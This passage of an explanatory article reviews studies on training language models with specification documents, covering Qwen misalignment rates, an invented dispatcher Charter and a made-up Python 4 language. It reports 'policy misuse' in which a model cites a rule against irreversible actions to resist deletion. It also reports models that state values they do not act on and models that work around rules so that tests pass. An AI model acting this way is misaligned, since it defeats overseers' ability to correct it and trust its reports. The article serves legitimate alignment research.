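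After training on 41 million tokens of documents, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many sample replies to match its usual result. Qwen3 needed about a sixtieth as many when the replies had no reasoning, and a tenth when they did. The reduction in total text is smaller because the documents are training text too. If a sample reply has 500 tokens, which is a guess, the 80,000 replies in the largest run contain 40 million tokens, about as many as the documents.

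When fine-tuned on enough replies that included reasoning, Qwen3 came close to zero misalignment without any documents, so the test was too easy to show whether documents helped. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the documents' benefit may not last if a developer does extensive reasoning training afterwards.

### Rules with reasons and rules with more rules

A specification can guide a model by explaining its rules or by adding detail to them. Li and colleagues compared these approaches using three specifications that shared five rules. The first only stated the rules. The second also explained the values behind each one. The third divided each rule into many smaller rules and was as long as the second. They trained one model for each specification, all on the same amount of text.

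Adding extra rules or explanations to the bare rules reduced misalignment. The explanations did more to prevent what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model cites its safety rules to justify harm. For example, a model might claim that a rule against irreversible actions requires it to resist deletion. In Qwen2.5, the rate of policy misuse was 20% with bare rules, 12% with extra rules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and zero.

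This is better evidence about reasons than the experiment by Khursheed and colleagues, because the explanations were specific to each rule and did not rest on loyalty to a country. However, Khursheed and colleagues also rewarded their models for harmful answers, and no one has tested whether the better explanations would still influence a model rewarded that way.

### A charter, a cheaper crew and 164 examples

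Baines and colleagues set their charter test in an invented world so that a model couldn't rely on what it had learnt in pretraining. In this world, an AI dispatcher assigns crews to voyages. Under the Charter, a crew must have enough skill, the right specialty and fewer than three voyages that week. Among the crews that qualify, the dispatcher must choose the one with the fewest voyages that year, and further rules settle ties. Price is not one of the Charter's criteria, but a dispatcher with the rival motive picks the cheapest crew.

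Some models trained on documents about dispatchers who follow the Charter, others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, and a control group on general text only. The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, had 110 billion parameters. Its main run used 190 million tokens of documents, counting four passes through the same text, mixed with an equal amount of general text as replay. All the models then had basic instruction tuning and trained on 8,192 sample assignments.

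The documents GLM read before fine-tuning determined whether it learned to favour the Charter's crew or the cheapest crew from ambiguous samples, in which the two were the same. In the test they were different, and the Charter's crew cost about 1.5 times as much on average. GLM picked the Charter's crew 90% of the time after reading about the Charter, and the cheapest crew 92% of the time after reading about profit. The control model picked the Charter's crew 37% of the time and the cheapest 55%.

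The researchers then replaced 164 of the samples, or 2%, with ones that clearly favoured the other motive. The Charter reader then made the Charter choice 13% of the time, down from 90%, and the profit reader made the cheapest choice 46% of the time, down from 92%. The next table gives the percentage of Charter choices for three models and both kinds of clear sample.

| Model | Documents read | All samples ambiguous | 164 favour the Charter | 164 favour profit |
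|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | General text only | 22 | 65 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Charter, 50 million tokens | 65 | 88 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | General text only | 43 | 85 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Charter, 190 million tokens | 75 | 91 | 5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | General text only | 37 | 77 | 5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Charter, 190 million tokens | 90 | 92 | 13 |

The 2% figure understates how one-sided the evidence was. The other 98% of the samples fitted both motives, so all the samples that distinguished between them supported the same one. An ideal learner would have changed its conclusion too. The result is still bad news for developers, who might hope that a well-prepared model would treat a few bad examples as mistakes.

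The table also shows that adding 164 samples that favoured the Charter, with no Charter documents, did as well as 50 million tokens of documents in the smaller Gemma model and better than 190 million in the larger one. In GLM, the documents did better. Combining the samples with documents scored highest in all three models, but a developer who can write a couple of hundred clear examples should do that first.

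More reading gave little extra protection. After a billion tokens of Charter documents, GLM still picked the Charter's crew only 17% of the time once its samples included the 164 that favoured profit. Reading about profit had a stronger lasting effect. The model that had read about profit still chose the cheapest crew more often than the Charter's, by 46% to 38%, although Baines and colleagues describe the preference as reversed in both directions. The control model chose the cheapest crew only 9% of the time after the same 164 samples. Most of these figures come from a single training run, so small differences between them may not mean much.

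The clear samples also changed how the model treated price. After the ambiguous samples, the Charter reader kept choosing the Charter's crew as that crew's price rose. After the 164 profit samples, it chose that crew less often as the premium grew.

### When the other examples are on the right side

In the dispatch test, 164 samples favoured profit and none supported the Charter. Baines and colleagues also repeated the agentic misalignment experiment with opposing examples, but in that experiment the other replies did show the intended behaviour. With no opposing replies, Qwen2.5's misalignment rate was 6% with documents and 44% without. Replacing 2% of the replies with ones that contradicted the specification raised these rates to 31% and 65%.

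An ideal learner would have changed less, because 98% of the examples favoured the specification. One possible reason for the large change is that the effects of harmful examples spread unusually widely, as in emergent misalignment. The documents still halved the rate when 2% of replies opposed the specification, but at 20% the model trained on them was back at 67%, the level of the original chat model. Qwen3 was more resistant and returned to its original level only when 80% of replies opposed the specification.

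Li and colleagues found their method more robust to opposing examples. Baines and colleagues point out that the earlier curve for Qwen2.5 starts at about 50% misalignment with no opposing examples, whereas the main result for the same training is 5%. Starting that high leaves the curve little room to rise as opposing examples are added.

Training on documents first can also limit the harm from bad advice in the fine-tuning data. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes models trained first on specially designed documents and then on risky advice. One of them gave misaligned answers to 21% of questions like those in the fine-tuning data and 17% of other questions, compared with 49% and 41% for a model that was not trained on the documents.

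Inoculation prompting is a simpler method that adds an instruction to the training prompts asking for the bad behaviour, so that the model learns to behave badly only when told to. It did better on the first kind of question and about as well on the second. A developer who knows which data is bad may therefore not need special documents.

### Rules that fine-tuning never shows

A specification covers more than any set of examples can show, so developers hope that a model will follow the parts it has only read about. Two Charter rules test this because they never decided a sample assignment. Besides the rise from 19% to 53% in GLM, Baines and colleagues found a rise from 26% to 37% in the larger Gemma model. Documents weren't necessary for the rules that did appear in the samples, since the control models followed those almost perfectly.

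About half of the Charter documents worked through a case from start to finish, much as a fine-tuning example would. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for the two missing rules with plain descriptions, the gain from reading was "reduced by a factor of 0.73" in GLM and 0.35 in Gemma. The phrase is ambiguous. The gain fell from 34 points to about 25 in GLM and from 11 to about 4 in Gemma if those shares remained, or to about 9 and 7 if they were lost.

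In a simpler version of the test, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model read documents with no worked cases for any rule and was then fine-tuned on ambiguous samples. It picked the Charter's crew 37% of the time, compared with 65% after the usual documents and 22% after general text. Much of the effect of reading therefore came from the worked cases in the documents.

A repeat of the experiment used Python 4, an invented programming language whose rules include ending every line with two semicolons and writing "AND" in capitals. The fine-tuning examples used four of the rules and left out four others. In the largest model, use of the demonstrated rules rose from 76% to 91% during fine-tuning, while use of the others fell from 75% to 50%. Perhaps fine-tuning on a thousand correct programs that left out those rules taught the model that they were unnecessary.

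### What reinforcement learning does to the effect

Baines and colleagues also replaced supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous assignments. They took the finished chat version of a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters and added the weight changes from training on the Charter documents. The Charter reader ended only 8 points ahead of the control when it answered without reasoning first, and both usually chose the cheapest crew.

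The effect was weak in this model even with supervised fine-tuning. After supervised fine-tuning on the same assignments, the model that had read the Charter picked the Charter's crew 40% of the time and the control model did so 20% of the time, according to the full results, although the paper's text gives the gap as 34 points. Both models already leaned slightly towards the cheapest crew before any training on assignments. Choosing a crew for either reason earned the full reward, so reinforcement learning may have only strengthened that existing preference.

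Reinforcement learning did less damage when the model reasoned before answering. The model that had read about the Charter started with a moderate lead over the control and lost only a little of it. Its reasoning often used ideas from the Charter, and sometimes quoted phrases it had seen only in the documents, before it picked the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

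OpenAI had earlier seen a similar loss with stories about good and bad AI systems. After reasoning training on mathematics, code and questions, the stories still affected a model's choices on questions similar to the stories, but less than in the original study by Tice and colleagues. In realistic chat tests, the model behaved somewhat better with either set of stories than with none, so the subject of AI safety may have mattered more than how the AI systems in the stories behaved.

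In these experiments, the rewards did not depend on whether the model followed the values in the documents. Kutasov and colleagues rewarded harmless conduct that agreed with their documents, and the benefit lasted. OpenAI's training on beneficial traits went further by rewarding the values directly. According to The Decoder's news report *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, harmful fine-tuning then eroded those traits less, but no one has directly compared this approach with Anthropic's use of a constitution.

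### Why the results look so different

The two main studies of reading before fine-tuning disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In both, the documents strongly affected how models behaved after clean supervised fine-tuning. Li and colleagues' main experiments ended at that stage, while Baines and colleagues then added conflicting examples and reinforcement learning.

The kind of value also matters. A model that favours affordable things can infer that it should prefer a bus to a taxi, because pretraining taught it a lot about what things cost. But no general value implies that a crew with more deferrals this quarter should go before one with fewer. The model has to recall that rule and apply it at the right point, much as it would a newly learnt fact. Dai and colleagues found that models often fail to use such facts even when they can recite them. The weak results for missing Charter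 rules are therefore poor evidence about whether honesty would extend to a new situation.

The sample replies also differed. Most dispatch samples contained only a line naming the chosen crew, whereas the best Qwen results came from replies with full reasoning. Baines and colleagues tried adding a short phrase to each sample to show that the dispatcher was following the Charter, and it made little difference. But a phrase such as "sign-off complete under the Charter" gives a model much less to learn from than an argument about the specific case.

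The documents only work if the model is large enough. They had no effect on a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, no matter how many documents it was trained on. Baines and colleagues add that AI companies may have better methods than the published ones their study copied.

Commercial training normally includes messy data and reinforcement learning, so the stress tests are probably a better guide to what documents can do by themselves. The Qwen results better show what documents can add when later training is consistent with them.

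### A model that states values it does not act on

Two versions of GLM were trained on the same Charter documents. One was then fine-tuned only on ambiguous samples, and the other also on the 164 samples that favoured profit. Baines and colleagues gave both models a multiple-choice quiz on the Charter, asked how they would choose a crew, and posed everyday dilemmas, such as whether to honour a fairness policy when another supplier is cheaper. The two models gave nearly the same answers, but when picking a crew, one chose the Charter's crew 90% of the time and the other 13%.

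The second model could do this without lying. The documents taught it what the Charter contains, and the assignment samples didn't train it to forget that. They changed what it did when it received a list of crews and prices. Its answers about suppliers suggest that it had learnt a habit for one task rather than a general tendency to seek profit. But those answers only said what someone should do, so they can't show how it would act with a real supplier.

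An interview can therefore show reasonably well whether a model has learnt its specification, but it is a poor test of whether the model will follow it. Developers already accept that a model can learn its specification without following it. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its model specification around five values, including honesty and human agency. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version and that it was looking for training methods to help them internalise it.

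A better test gives the model a task in which its stated value and a plausible rival lead to different actions. The developer should vary how much the model must give up to follow the value, because it might do so only when the sacrifice is small. The test should also isolate each rule that matters and check how the model reached its answer. In the Python 4 experiment, models solved more and more of the problems meant for the missing rules, but nearly always by working around those rules. Scoring only whether the programs were correct would have suggested that the models had learnt the rules.

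Developers should repeat the test after every later stage of training, since a small change in the data reversed the choices without changing the interview answers. If a model fails, putting the rules in its prompt may help. A Gemma model that had read about the Charter improved when the prompt listed the rules in full, but not when the prompt only told it to follow the Charter.

If the retailer can train the model's weights, documents about honest selling are a useful addition, and they should include worked cases as well as principles. It should start, though, with a few hundred replies in which honesty loses the sale, such as telling a customer that no desk in the shop will fit the alcove. It should also search its old sales chats for replies in which dishonesty won the sale, because even 2% may be too many. To test the result, it can ask the assistant about the same weak shelf and aquarium,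 change the profit stated in the assistant's instructions from €5 to €500, and see whether the answer changes.
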